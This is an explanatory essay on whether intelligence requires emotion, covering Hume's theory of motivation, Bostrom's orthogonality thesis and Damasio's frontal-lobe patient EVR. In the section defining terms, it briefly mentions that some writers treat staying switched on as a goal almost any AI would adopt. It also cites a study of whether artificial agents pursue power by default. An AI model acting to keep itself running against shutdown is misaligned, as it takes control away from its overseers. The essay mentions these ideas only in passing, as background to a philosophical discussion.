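# Does intelligence need emotion? Hume, Damasio's patients and the goals an AI could have

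## What it could mean to say that intelligence needs emotion

For most of Western history, the usual view was that intelligence does not need emotion. Plato and Aristotle saw emotion as a source of irrationality, and the Stoics wanted to control most emotions or eliminate them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume as a notable exception, because he thought reason only finds the means to ends that the passions set. In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa and the neurologist Antonio Damasio independently argued that people need emotions to decide well. Most emotion theorists now agree that emotions do something useful. The debate has since turned to machines and what goals a very intelligent one could have.

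Much of the modern interest in this question comes from a puzzle about brain damage. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes a patient, known as EVR, who seemed to keep his basic intellectual abilities after damage to the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. Yet he could spend hours failing to choose a restaurant, and he lost all his savings in a business partnership that his family and friends had warned him against. Damasio's explanation is that such patients reason normally but lack the emotional reactions that steer other people's choices. Even if he is right about them, it isn't obvious what follows for minds in general. "Intelligence needs emotion" can mean at least four different things, and some are much harder to establish than others.

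### The terms

Alea, an invented character in the same encyclopedia, opens her fridge and finds spoiled food. She feels sick, her heart slows, her nose wrinkles, she starts thinking about how to get rid of it, and she badly wants not to touch it. Suppose the food is chicken, it is nine in the evening, and she has not eaten since lunch.

Alea's disgust is an *emotion*, a patterned reaction of body and brain that marks something as good or bad for the individual. A *feeling* is the conscious experience of such a reaction, in her case the nausea. In ordinary speech the two words are nearly interchangeable. Most theorists distinguish them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), although a few influential researchers still identify emotions with conscious experiences. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to build emotion into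 AI, defines artificial emotion as the integration of emotion states into a system's internal representations and decisions. It adds that this does not directly imply that the system feels anything as a human would, so by this definition a machine could have something like disgust without experiencing anything.

Her hunger is a *drive*, a standing internal push towards some kind of outcome, whether or not she feels it. It was there before she opened the fridge. Some writers on AI use the word instead for goals that almost any AI would adopt because they are useful, such as staying switched on. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds this use misleading, pointing out that nobody would normally say a person has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, however good the reasons for doing it.

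Alea now wants food, but not the bad chicken. Her *motivational system* is whatever makes some outcomes count as better than others for her and turns that ranking into action. Here, it ranks eggs above the chicken and leads her to reach for the pan. The definition is deliberately minimal, so it covers hunger and disgust but would also cover a line of software that did the same job.

*Practical intelligence* is skill at choosing and carrying out actions that serve one's goals. Alea shows it when she remembers that the corner shop shuts at ten and gets there in time to buy the eggs. Solving problems on paper is a separate ability. She could get full marks in a food hygiene exam and still eat the chicken, and EVR had roughly that kind of trouble.

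That leaves the *final goal*, which an agent pursues for its own sake. Alea walks to the shop to get eggs, and she gets eggs to have supper. Her final goal may be to enjoy the meal or to stay well, and she may not know which. Bostrom suspects that people often don't know precisely what their final goals are. A chess program's final goal is easier to identify because somebody wrote it down.

### Four claims

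With these terms the slogan comes apart into four claims:

- The *motive claim*: no agent acts without some motivational state. If Alea wanted nothing whatever, she could know everything there is to know about the chicken and go on standing in front of the fridge.
- The *guidance claim*: good choice with limited time and knowledge needs quick evaluative signals as well as explicit reasoning. Disgust rules out the chicken at once, and Alea never has to estimate how many bacteria are on it.
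- The *body claim*: those signals must be bodily emotions or feelings. On this view a mental note reading "spoiled" could not replace the turning stomach.
- The *goal-limit claim*: because intelligence depends on emotion or drives, a highly intelligent agent could not hold just any final goal. Alea's cleverness grew up around needs such as eating, and nobody could lift it out and set it to work on, say, counting grains of sand.

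De Sousa clearly holds the guidance claim. Any decision involves endless facts that might matter, and an agent that checked each one for relevance would never act. Philosophers call this the frame problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Sousa's answer is that emotions control what stands out. A hiker who is afraid of a bear attends to the ways of escape and spends no time deciding what to ignore. Damasio adds a brain mechanism that involves the body. *The role of emotion in decision-making*, a review of work on neurological patients, links their poor everyday decisions to damage that disrupts "somatic" (bodily) signals but spares most basic cognitive functions. Because this evidence supports both the guidance claim and the claim about the body, it is easy to treat the two as one.

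The word "emotion" adds to the confusion. Theorists broadly agree on what a typical episode contains: an evaluation, changes in the body, a feeling, a facial expression, an urge to act and a shift of attention. They disagree about which of these are essential, so what the slogan means depends on the definition. Some theorists define emotions as motivational states. For them, "no action without emotion" is nearly true by definition, since it means little more than "no action without a motive". Those who define emotions as evaluations will read the same words as the guidance claim. The psychologist William James held that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes as they occur, and his followers will read them as the body claim.

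Some of the evidence in the debate over AI doesn't bear on any of the four claims. Critics of artificial emotion cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people worked with a robot on an assembly task. People found the robot more personable when it apologised and showed emotion, but the task took significantly longer than with a neutral version. This is a fair objection to chatty robots, but the experiment varied what the robot displayed, and the four claims are about what happens inside an agent when it chooses.

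### Accepting one claim and rejecting another

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. It has a motivational system in the thin sense, since 20 degrees counts as better than 15 and the device acts on the difference. The thermostat surely does not care about the temperature, but people who object on that ground have a richer idea of motive in mind and need to explain what caring adds to the ranking and the action. On the thin reading, the motive claim is easy to accept and has no particular connection with emotion.

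It doesn't imply the guidance claim either. A program that plays noughts and crosses shows this better than the thermostat, which hardly chooses. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, and a computer can run through all of them. The program only needs to judge whether each line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so it needs a goal but not hunches. Someone could think that all good decision-making works this way in principle, with desire supplying the goal and explicit reasoning doing the rest. The guidance claim contradicts this view only for agents with limited time and knowledge, though that includes every agent we know of.

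Even chess is too big for the exhaustive method. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) assumes about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, which gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A traditional chess program therefore looks only some way ahead and scores the position it reaches. In the crudest versions, the score is a count of the pieces left on each side, with a queen worth about nine pawns. The score substitutes for the search that the program cannot do, so it is the kind of quick evaluative signal that the guidance claim requires. But the program has no body, and nothing bad happens to it when it loses. At least for chess, then, one can accept the guidance claim and reject the body claim. A defender of the body claim can reasonably reply that chess is a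 closed world with fixed rules, and that picking a business partner is nothing like it. This reply implies that agents without bodily signals will choose badly once the situation is open enough, so evidence can help to settle the dispute.

Even if the body claim is entirely true, and nobody chooses well without a body that reacts, it doesn't follow that the body fixes the final goal. A stamp collector's pulse quickens at a rare misprint. A monk who has given up sex and property may rely on pangs of guilt to keep his vows. The two men have much the same bodies, with the same evolutionary history, but their reactions have become attached to very different ends. There may be some ends to which no human body's reactions could become attached, but that is a further claim and needs its own argument.

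One can also hold the goal-limit claim without the body claim, as Heylighen nearly does. He says that large language models have no drives of their own and lack the vulnerable body that feeling requires, but he denies that their intelligence can be separated from values. An agent that judged every step only by its effect on a single measure, such as the number of paperclips in the world, would, he argues, face the frame problem at its worst, because it would have more possibilities to evaluate than any computer could get through. He thinks real intelligence avoids this by filtering options through many values at once, and that language models have absorbed theirs from human writing. He concludes that an obsessive paperclip maker would not be very intelligent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also doubts that intelligence can be separated from goals, but her argument in *Why AI is Harder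 Than We Think* (2021) starts from how closely emotions and desires are tied to the rest of human intelligence.

The chess figures support the first half of Heylighen's argument, that an intelligent agent needs some quick evaluations. That doesn't clearly mean it needs roughly *these* ones. In losing chess, where each player tries to get rid of all their pieces, exhaustive search is just as hopeless at the start of the game, so a program needs shortcuts just as much. But it needs different shortcuts, and programmers can supply them. The real disagreement between the two sides is whether the same is true of strange goals in the open world.

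### The orthogonality thesis

The goal-limit claim denies Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". This means that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can be combined "with more or less any final goal". In his deliberately silly examples, an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about working out the decimals of pi for ever.

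Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". That is close to practical intelligence, and narrower than wisdom or what some philosophers call rationality. He illustrates the difference with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his own pleasures and pains like anyone else, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday, so he would rather plan for agony on a Tuesday than for a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, which is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. A critic who includes kindness or good sense in the meaning of "intelligence" is therefore using the word differently from Bostrom.

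Bostrom's thesis fits well with Hume's view that belief alone does not motivate, since on that view an agent could learn any number of facts without acquiring a new goal. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not rely on it. Even if beliefs could motivate, it would be enough for his purposes that an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override them.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, so a thermostat could not aim at a just society. A goal must also be connected with the way a system makes decisions before it counts as that system's goal, and this takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Writing "maximise human happiness" on a thermostat's casing would not give it that goal. And a few goals would lead a system to destroy its own intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and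 urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats all of these as weak constraints. The one about connecting goals with decisions may deserve more attention than he gives it, since people who stress the role of emotion can be read as saying that this connection is most of what having a goal requires, and that a goal without thousands of small evaluations to support it would hardly affect a system's decisions.

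The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely, so it could be true even if every AI ever made turned out to be benevolent. It also doesn't imply that the possible agents would be easy to build. Bostrom says in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard in practice, even for people who already knew how to produce the intelligence. He suspects that a simple goal such as calculating pi would be easier to build in than human values, but that is a guess about engineering and not part of the thesis.

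*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more modest version of the thesis, roughly that being very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This version is enough to support many worries about AI. Refuting Bostrom's own wording requires showing that a wide range of combinations of intelligence and final goals is impossible, not just that no known mind has them.

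The motive claim can be tested on patients who lose their drive but keep their abilities, and the guidance claim on brain-damaged patients playing gambling games and on game-playing programs. The body claim can be tested on people with weak bodily signals, language models, and machines built with bodily needs. No such experiment can settle the goal-limit claim on its own, because that claim is about what is possible. The cases can only supply premises for an argument about it.

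## Hume's argument that reason alone moves no one to act

The classic defence of the motive claim takes up only a few pages of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason on its own can neither start an action nor hold a passion back. He uses this to reject a picture he thinks most philosophers share, in which reason and passion fight for control of a person and the virtuous take reason's side. "Passion" here covers what people today would call emotions, feelings and desires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*. "Reason" means working out what is true.

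### The argument in the *Treatise*

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. One compares ideas with each other, as in mathematics, and the other works out from experience what causes what. He expects few people to dispute that the first kind alone never moves anyone to act. In his example, a merchant adds up his accounts with someone to find out what sum will settle his debt. He learns the amount from the addition, but he already wanted to pay.

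Causal reasoning changes what people do, but Hume argues that it does so only by directing an existing desire or aversion. We first expect pain or pleasure from something and so feel averse or drawn to it. The feeling then spreads to whatever we believe will bring that thing about or prevent it. Someone with toothache who learns that a dentist can cure it begins to want a dentist, while someone who believes cloves will cure it looks for cloves instead. The pain moves them both, and their beliefs determine only how they seek relief. Hume writes that it can never "in the least concern us" to know that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both.

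This step rests more on observation than on logic, and it is less secure than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on Hume's own theory, only experience reveals what causes what, so he can hardly rule out in advance that some belief causes action. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he even says that beliefs about future pleasure and pain produce desires. Perhaps the most charitable reading is that such beliefs produce desires only in creatures that already care about pleasure and pain. But then he is describing how creatures like us are built, and he hasn't proved anything about all possible minds.

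Hume derives a second conclusion from the first. A passion pushes a person toward an action, and only an opposing push can stop it. If reason could supply that push, it could also have moved the person when nothing stood in its way, and he has just argued that it can't. So reason cannot resist a passion even for a moment. He therefore writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He means that people use reason to work out how to get what they want, and will fail if they reason badly, but that reason never sets their final goals. He doesn't mean that reason is feeble or that people should do whatever they feel like.

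Hume's third argument is that a passion cannot contradict reason, because only a representation can disagree with the facts. A belief about the height of a wall can be false because it represents the wall. A passion, he says, is "an original existence" and not a copy of anything. When he is angry, he no more refers to something else than when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. The comparison with height is hard to accept, since people are usually angry *at* someone *about* something. Hume's modern followers generally grant that a desire is about something and distinguish desires from beliefs in other ways.

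Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two loose senses. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, like a child's fear of a monster under the bed, or it may lead a person to choose means that won't work. In both cases the belief is at fault, and the passion ends without resistance once the person sees that the belief is false. In Hume's example, he longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stops longing for it when someone convinces him that it isn't.

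A preference that involves no mistake of that sort is not contrary to reason. Hume's notorious example is that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. His next example, which is quoted less often, is that it is equally not contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort, so the passage does not defend selfishness. A man with the first preference need not have made any factual error. Others can still call him a monster, because on Hume's view moral blame comes from sentiment and is not an accusation of bad reasoning.

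Hume argues that in the everyday cases where reason seems to overrule a passion, another passion has won, one too quiet to notice. A man who badly wants a third drink, for example, may think of the drive home and put the glass down, and feel that reason has beaten his desire. Reasoning usually produces no particular feeling, and neither do some desires, so people mistake those desires for reasoning. Hume calls them *calm passions*. They include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good, and are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". For Hume, what we call strength of mind is the victory of calm passions over violent ones.

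How strongly a passion moves someone to act is therefore separate from how strongly they feel it. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, retells Hume's illustration from ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks. The Athenians heard only that the plan was very advantageous and very unjust, and they rejected it unanimously. Hume disagreed with a historian who took this as proof of their passion for justice. He thought it showed how little an abstract word like "advantage" affects the imagination, and that they might have voted differently if they had been able to picture burning ships. The explanation is neat, but it shows a risk in Hume's method. If he may assume a hidden calm passion whenever no passion is visible, it is hard to see what could count against him.

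### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

Philosophers now defend a tidier version called the *Humean theory of motivation*. Roughly, every action requires a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will help to bring it about. Finlay (2023) begins *Motivation to the Means* with a simple case. He wants a soda and believes that putting coins in a vending machine will get him one, so he puts them in. If he didn't want a soda, he would walk past, even though he knew how the machine worked. He would also keep his coins if he wanted a soda but an "out of order" sign convinced him that the machine wouldn't give him one.

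The same pattern explains choices between options. In Sinhababu's version, motivation grows with the strength of the desire and with the person's confidence that the action will succeed, and people start doing whatever they are most motivated to do. If Finlay prefers soda to water but thinks that half the time the machine takes his coins and dispenses nothing, he may well drink tap water instead.

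Sinhababu's second principle is that reasoning can give a person a new desire only if it starts from a desire the person already has. Wanting soda can lead to wanting change for the vending machine, but information about soda could not by itself produce the desire for soda. Without this principle, someone could accept that every action needs a desire and still hold that reason alone can move people to act, by creating the desire itself.

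Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) gives the best-known argument that action requires a desire. It relies on a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call *direction of fit*. Elizabeth Anscombe had illustrated this difference with a man who buys groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the list says butter and the man takes margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it. Beliefs are like the record because they should fit the world, while desires are like the list because people try to make the world fit them.

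Smith turns this into a difference in how the two states behave. The belief that there is a soda in my hand tends to disappear when I see that my hand is empty. The desire for a soda in my hand tends to survive that sight and to set me looking for one. His argument then has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
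3. Only a desire is a state that the world must fit.

It follows that every motivating reason includes a desire. The argument depends most on the third premise. Hopes and wishes also seem to be states that the world must fit, and according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith responds by replacing "desire" with the wider term "pro-attitude". This change makes the theory easier to defend but less informative.

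A more serious difficulty is that a single state might both work as a belief and motivate. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* lists philosophers who believe in such states, called "besires", as one of the two main camps that reject the Humean theory. Smith's test excludes a state that both vanishes and persists in response to the same fact, but a besire needn't do that. Someone convinced that she ought to help could lose that conviction when she hears a good argument that helping is wrong, but keep it, and still be moved by it, when she sees that nobody has helped. Smith's premises don't rule this out unless one already assumes that no belief can motivate.

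### Could a belief do the work alone?

Thomas Nagel thinks that beliefs alone can move a person to act. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he distinguishes desires that simply arise, such as hunger, from desires that a person reaches by thinking. Philippa Foot, who was persuaded by him, gives the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. Nagel agrees that the man wants to avoid tomorrow's hunger, but argues that saying he has this desire may only be another way of saying that the prospect of hunger moved him. The desire follows logically from the fact that the man acted for that reason, and it need not be among the causes of his action.

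If, as Nagel argues, the thought of my own future hunger can move me without an earlier desire, then the thought of somebody else's pain might too, and a callous person would be making a mistake.

Pigden replies in *A Niggle at Nagel* that the inference doesn't work. If John is a son, then by definition he has or had parents, but nobody concludes that they had no part in producing him. Likewise, the shopper's desire could follow from the description of his action and still have caused him to go to the shop.

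According to Pigden, a real desire would dispose a person to take any of several routes to the same end. If the first shop is shut, a man who really wants to avoid hunger tomorrow tries another one or borrows some eggs. Pigden finds it conceivable but psychologically weird that someone would go to that one shop because he believes it will prevent hunger, yet do nothing else he believed would prevent it. I think this concession matters as much as the criticism, since it means that the Humean theory is not true by definition and needs evidence about how agents work.

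John McDowell extended Nagel's idea to morality in a 1978 paper. He says that when someone sees that an act will serve his interests, his view of the facts can explain the act on its own, and the desire we credit him with is "simply consequential". McDowell argues that a virtuous person likewise sees a situation in a particular way, and that anyone who shared that view would find a reason to act. Pigden objects that McDowell borrows Nagel's argument and offers no other. Suppose that two people see a stranger fall in the street and only one stops. McDowell would say that the other hasn't fully seen what the situation requires, while a Humean would say that she has seen it and doesn't care. Both explanations fit the behaviour, so we need something else to decide between them.

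Sinhababu argues that desires do more than cause actions. They make us pleased when success looks likelier and displeased when it looks less likely, they draw our attention to whatever we connect with the goal, and vivid images make them stronger. They also come in two "flavours". The hope of a good meal brings delight or disappointment, while the wish not to miss a flight brings relief or anxiety. Someone who acts from duty, dreads letting people down and is relieved when it's over shows signs of the second kind. Humeans can explain her feelings and her action with a single desire, while their opponents need a belief that moves her and something else to explain the dread. This also answers the worry that Humeans rely on passions no one can detect, because the theory would be in trouble if people regularly acted without any of these signs.

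I find that fairly persuasive about people. However, Sinhababu defends the theory only as a truth about human psychology, and he says he does not think it holds for every possible agent. A theory that identifies desire by its links with pleasure, attention and anxiety has to be limited in this way. Smith's thinner notion of desire applies to more kinds of agent, but it explains less about what a desire is like.

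### Does means-end reasoning need a rule of its own?

The vending machine example raises another problem. Nagel noted that thirst moves people to drink, but that it is not obvious how it could move anyone to put a metal disc in a slot. Knowledge of coins and machines is necessary, but he thinks we still need to explain how it combines with thirst. A Humean can answer that human brains happen to work that way. Christine Korsgaard replies, in a passage that Finlay quotes, that we can imagine a being who works out the means to her ends but is not moved to take them, or even one who is moved to do whatever would frustrate her ends. Patients who lose their drive but keep their abilities may come close to the first. Such beings seem to be getting something wrong, and the fact that our brains happen to work differently does not explain what.

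Korsgaard (1999) develops the point in *The Myth of Egoism* with the example of a woman making a martini, who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar that she takes for vodka. She is mistaken but not irrational, because her action makes sense given what she believes. If people always take what they believe to be the means to their ends, and every apparent exception is either a factual mistake or a sign that the person didn't want the end after all, then nobody can ever violate the rule "take the means to your ends" as judged by her own beliefs. Korsgaard concludes that it would then not be a rule of reason. "You really ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would only predict what you would do if you understood your situation. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she makes the stronger claim that reason cannot require us to take the means to our ends unless it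 also requires some ends. If she is right, nobody can accept means-end rationality as the only requirement of reason.

Finlay replies that wanting an end already includes being moved towards the means. On his analysis, to desire something is simply to be motivated to bring it about, which involves mental activity directed at that aim. A person who knew exactly how to get a soda, had nothing against doing it and felt no inclination to do it would not want a soda. This still allows for ordinary weakness, since the man with toothache who keeps putting off the dentist is moved towards going, but his fear of the drill moves him more. Finlay can therefore explain procrastination without a special rule of reason, though Korsgaard can fairly ask what is wrong with the man if there is no such rule.

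In *Against All Reason?* Finlay accepts the sceptical consequence. He argues that a rule about means and ends would have to be one that people can reasonably be expected to follow but could also break, and he finds no version that passes both tests. This leaves only the separate demands that come from each desire. Hume might have been content with this. He never says whether reason requires us to take the means to our ends or requires nothing of us, and scholars disagree about which he believed.

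The outcome of this dispute makes little difference to the claim that action needs a motive. Korsgaard's imagined being has knowledge and ends but does nothing, so she is hardly a counterexample. The dispute matters more for what counts as a failure of reason, and especially for whether some ends are themselves irrational.

### What kind of motive, and which goals

Hume's argument supports the motive claim, at least for agents like us. It gives much less support to the view that the motive must be an emotion in the modern sense. His own psychology partly favors that view, since he classes passions among the mind's vivid impressions and traces most of them to pleasure and pain. But he also allows instincts that do not arise from either, and his calm passions are barely noticeable as feelings. For Smith, a desire is a set of dispositions to act given certain beliefs, so it does not require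 a racing heart, or any experience at all. Even a thermostat has a crude version of the two directions of fit, in its reading and its setting.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, sets a slightly higher bar, counting as agents all beings whose behaviour is complex enough to need explaining by desires and means-end beliefs. He includes human infants, kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects. He suggests that innate drives linked to perception and movement are desires in their most primitive form.

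The argument also seems to allow an agent to want anything. If reasoning only finds means to an end, then better reasoning finds better means, and a highly intelligent agent could spend its life protecting one finger. Hume's view therefore favours the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't establish it. Whatever sets an agent's ends might be unable to give a highly intelligent mind just any end, and ruling that out takes a separate argument about final goals.

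Smith shows that one can accept Hume's view of motivation while rejecting his view of ends. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that ideal reasoners would all converge on the same basic desires. He now says this argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each weigh the other's case as carefully as they can and still end up wanting different things. He sees no way to say which of them reasoned badly without first assuming what is worth wanting.

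Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. He thinks we can rank agents by how reliably they do what they have reason to do, just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. An agent is less reliable if he might sabotage his own later plans, or if others around him might. Smith concludes that ideal agents would want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and would want not to interfere with anyone. Even if he is right, a ruthless planner would only rank lower as an agent. Such a planner could still exist and be just as good at planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

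Bostrom uses Hume to answer one objection to the orthogonality thesis, which is that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that these beliefs would bring certain motives. If beliefs never motivate alone, the second step fails. He also describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong.

The first is an overriding desire, like that of Pigden's rational mantis from Mars, who has a taste for human brains. Even if knowing that eating people is wrong gives her some motive to stop, she will eat them anyway if she is hungry enough. To rule her out, a critic must claim that moral beliefs always outweigh desires, which is a much stronger claim than Nagel's about the shopper.

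Second, high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs at all. Grasping moral facts may take a special faculty that a superb planner could lack. An agent that deals with people may have to learn their morals to predict them, but for that it only needs to know what they *believe* is wrong. An anthropologist can predict who will refuse pork without coming to think that pork is forbidden.

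Bostrom's third possibility is a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs or desires, though someone could still build it to pursue any given final goal. A theory about whether beliefs can produce desires would not apply to it. The system would be an exception to Hume's psychology but not to the motive claim, because it would still need a motivational system in the minimal sense.

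## Patient EVR and the somatic marker hypothesis

EVR still had motives after his operation. He wanted to make money, marry again and start a travel business. On Hume's view, a creature with no passions would do nothing, but EVR did a great deal, much of it ruinous. His case therefore bears more on the guidance claim than on the motive claim. In explaining the case, Damasio also makes the body claim, because the quick evaluations he has in mind are bodily reactions.

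### What went wrong

EVR was a successful accountant of 35 when his personality began to change and doctors found a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio calls him Elliot and says the tumour had grown to the size of a small orange and was pushing both frontal lobes upwards. Surgeons removed it, together with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Most of the loss was in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and the right side lost more than the left. The areas that control movement and language survived.

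Paul Eslinger and Damasio published the first full report on EVR in 1985. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) summarises it. EVR went back to work after three months, then left to invest in a building partnership with a former colleague who had lost his own job. The partnership cost EVR his savings. Several employers then fired him for lateness and disorganisation. (Damasio's book puts the dismissals before the partnership.) His wife left him, he moved in with his parents, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. He then thought of marrying a minor socialite fourteen years older than him, and tried to get her to back a company that would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

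EVR also had trouble with small decisions. Shaving and washing his hair could take a whole day, and he couldn't buy a minor item without studying brands and prices at length. He refused to part with dead houseplants, six broken fans and three bags of empty orange juice cans. At work, he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's documents by date or by size, or he might stop sorting and read one of them carefully until evening. Damasio remarks that EVR was in a sense doing these steps too well, at the expense of the whole job.

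Yet he did well on almost every test. Two years after surgery his verbal IQ was 120, his performance IQ was 108 and his memory score was 140, on scales where the average is about 100. He also passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must find a hidden rule for sorting cards and switch to a new one when the examiner changes it. Patients with frontal damage often stick to the old rule. Clinicians at another institution concluded that his problems were emotional, not neurological, and recommended psychotherapy, which failed. He got his disability benefits back only after Damasio explained that brain damage had caused his failures.

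### Good answers and flat feelings

Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver used five tasks to test whether EVR had forgotten how people behave and what they expect of each other. He and Damasio published the work in 1991. In the first task, someone has broken a spouse's flowerpot, and EVR had to think of ways to keep the spouse from getting angry. In the second, a bank teller hands over too much money. EVR had to say what would happen next, and Saver counted how often EVR mentioned the consequences of an action. In the third, Saver gave him the happy ending of a story, such as a newcomer who has made good friends in the neighbourhood, and EVR had to describe the steps that led there. In the fourth, he looked at thirty cartoons of people together and chose the most likely next panel for each. The last was an interview about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's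 life.

EVR did better than the comparison group on the bank stories and at least as well on the flowerpot and cartoon tasks. He had no difficulty with the story endings, and his moral reasoning was at or above the level of most American men. After one session in which he had produced plenty of workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Damasio acknowledges that these tasks had limits. Only the moral interview required EVR to make a choice, and no one responded to what he proposed. In a real quarrel, an apology gets a reply, which changes the situation and calls for new options. The tasks were also almost entirely verbal. Damasio concludes that EVR had the relevant knowledge and could reason with it, but that something failed late in the process, when reasoning should have led to a choice.

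His knowledge may have been less complete than that. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 patients with vmPFC damage, 9 with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the vmPFC group was worse than the volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Someone who misreads these expressions may well trust the wrong business partner. But EVR's friends had warned him about his partner in plain words, so this can't be the whole explanation in his case.

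It took Damasio some time to notice that EVR's emotional reactions were also missing. EVR told the story of his own ruin like an uninvolved spectator, and Damasio found it more painful than EVR seemed to. In many hours of repetitive questioning, EVR never showed sadness or impatience. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, he said that subjects that used to stir him no longer produced any reaction, good or bad.

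Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, measured this loss in a group of patients. They recorded the *skin conductance response*, a brief rise in sweating that is treated as a sign of emotional arousal and detected by passing a weak current between two electrodes. The patients saw a long series of mostly dull slides with some disturbing pictures among them. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain responded strongly to the disturbing pictures, but the patients with frontal damage did not respond at all. They had paid attention, since afterwards they could describe what was sad or disgusting in each picture and roughly when it had appeared. One of them remarked, without being asked, that he knew the pictures ought to disturb him but they hadn't.

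The same patients reacted normally to a sudden loud noise, so their nerves and sweat glands still worked. They seem to have lost the connection between understanding a scene and reacting to it. However, they were sitting in silence with nothing to decide, so the experiment shows that their reactions were blunted but not that stronger reactions would have helped them to choose.

Damasio's most famous anecdote is about a patient with vmPFC damage whom he doesn't identify as Elliot. The man drove to the laboratory on icy roads one winter day. A woman ahead of him skidded, braked in panic and slid into a ditch. He crossed the same patch of ice calmly, following the proper procedure, and later described it all as if nothing much had happened. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The man spent most of half an hour going through reasons for and against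 each, including his other engagements and the possible weather. When the researchers finally told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and put his appointment book away.

Several investigators witnessed the episode. Neither date was clearly better, so the man's feelings would not have supplied the answer. Damasio argues that an ordinary person would soon have felt how silly and embarrassing the exercise was, and would have picked a date at random or let somebody else choose. On this account, emotion helps people see when a question does not deserve more thought.

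### Gage and other patients

Damasio presents EVR as a modern Phineas Gage. Gage was a railway foreman in Vermont when an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his skull in 1848. In 1868 his doctor, John Harlow, reported that Gage had become fitful, profane and unable to stick to a plan, and that his employers would not take him back. But Henry Bigelow of Harvard had earlier examined Gage and called him "quite recovered". According to Loring and Meador, 11 of the 14 references to Gage in American medical journals before 1868 followed Bigelow's version.

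Later writers often made the opposite mistake and exaggerated Gage's impairment. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, repeat the usual claim that Gage couldn't hold down a job, though they also cite a critique by Malcolm Macmillan, who wrote a book on the case. Harlow's 1868 report contradicts the claim. It records that Gage worked in a livery stable for about a year and a half, then spent nearly eight years in Chile, where he looked after horses and drove a six-horse coach. He must have kept or recovered a good deal of practical intelligence to do this. Little is also known about his emotions, as Damasio admits, so his case is weak evidence for a link between flat feelings and bad decisions.

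Another historical case is more awkward for Damasio. He cites a patient of Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield who injured both frontal lobes at sixteen and whose social behaviour then got worse. Loring and Meador report that when the man was 27, Penfield removed about a third of his frontal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and the man became considerate and popular. He joined the army, found work easily and managed his money, though he didn't save any. Hebb concluded that diseased tissue can do more harm than missing tissue. The case doesn't refute Damasio's theory, because Penfield may have left intact the parts that matter most to it, but it does show that even severe frontal damage doesn't always ruin someone's life.

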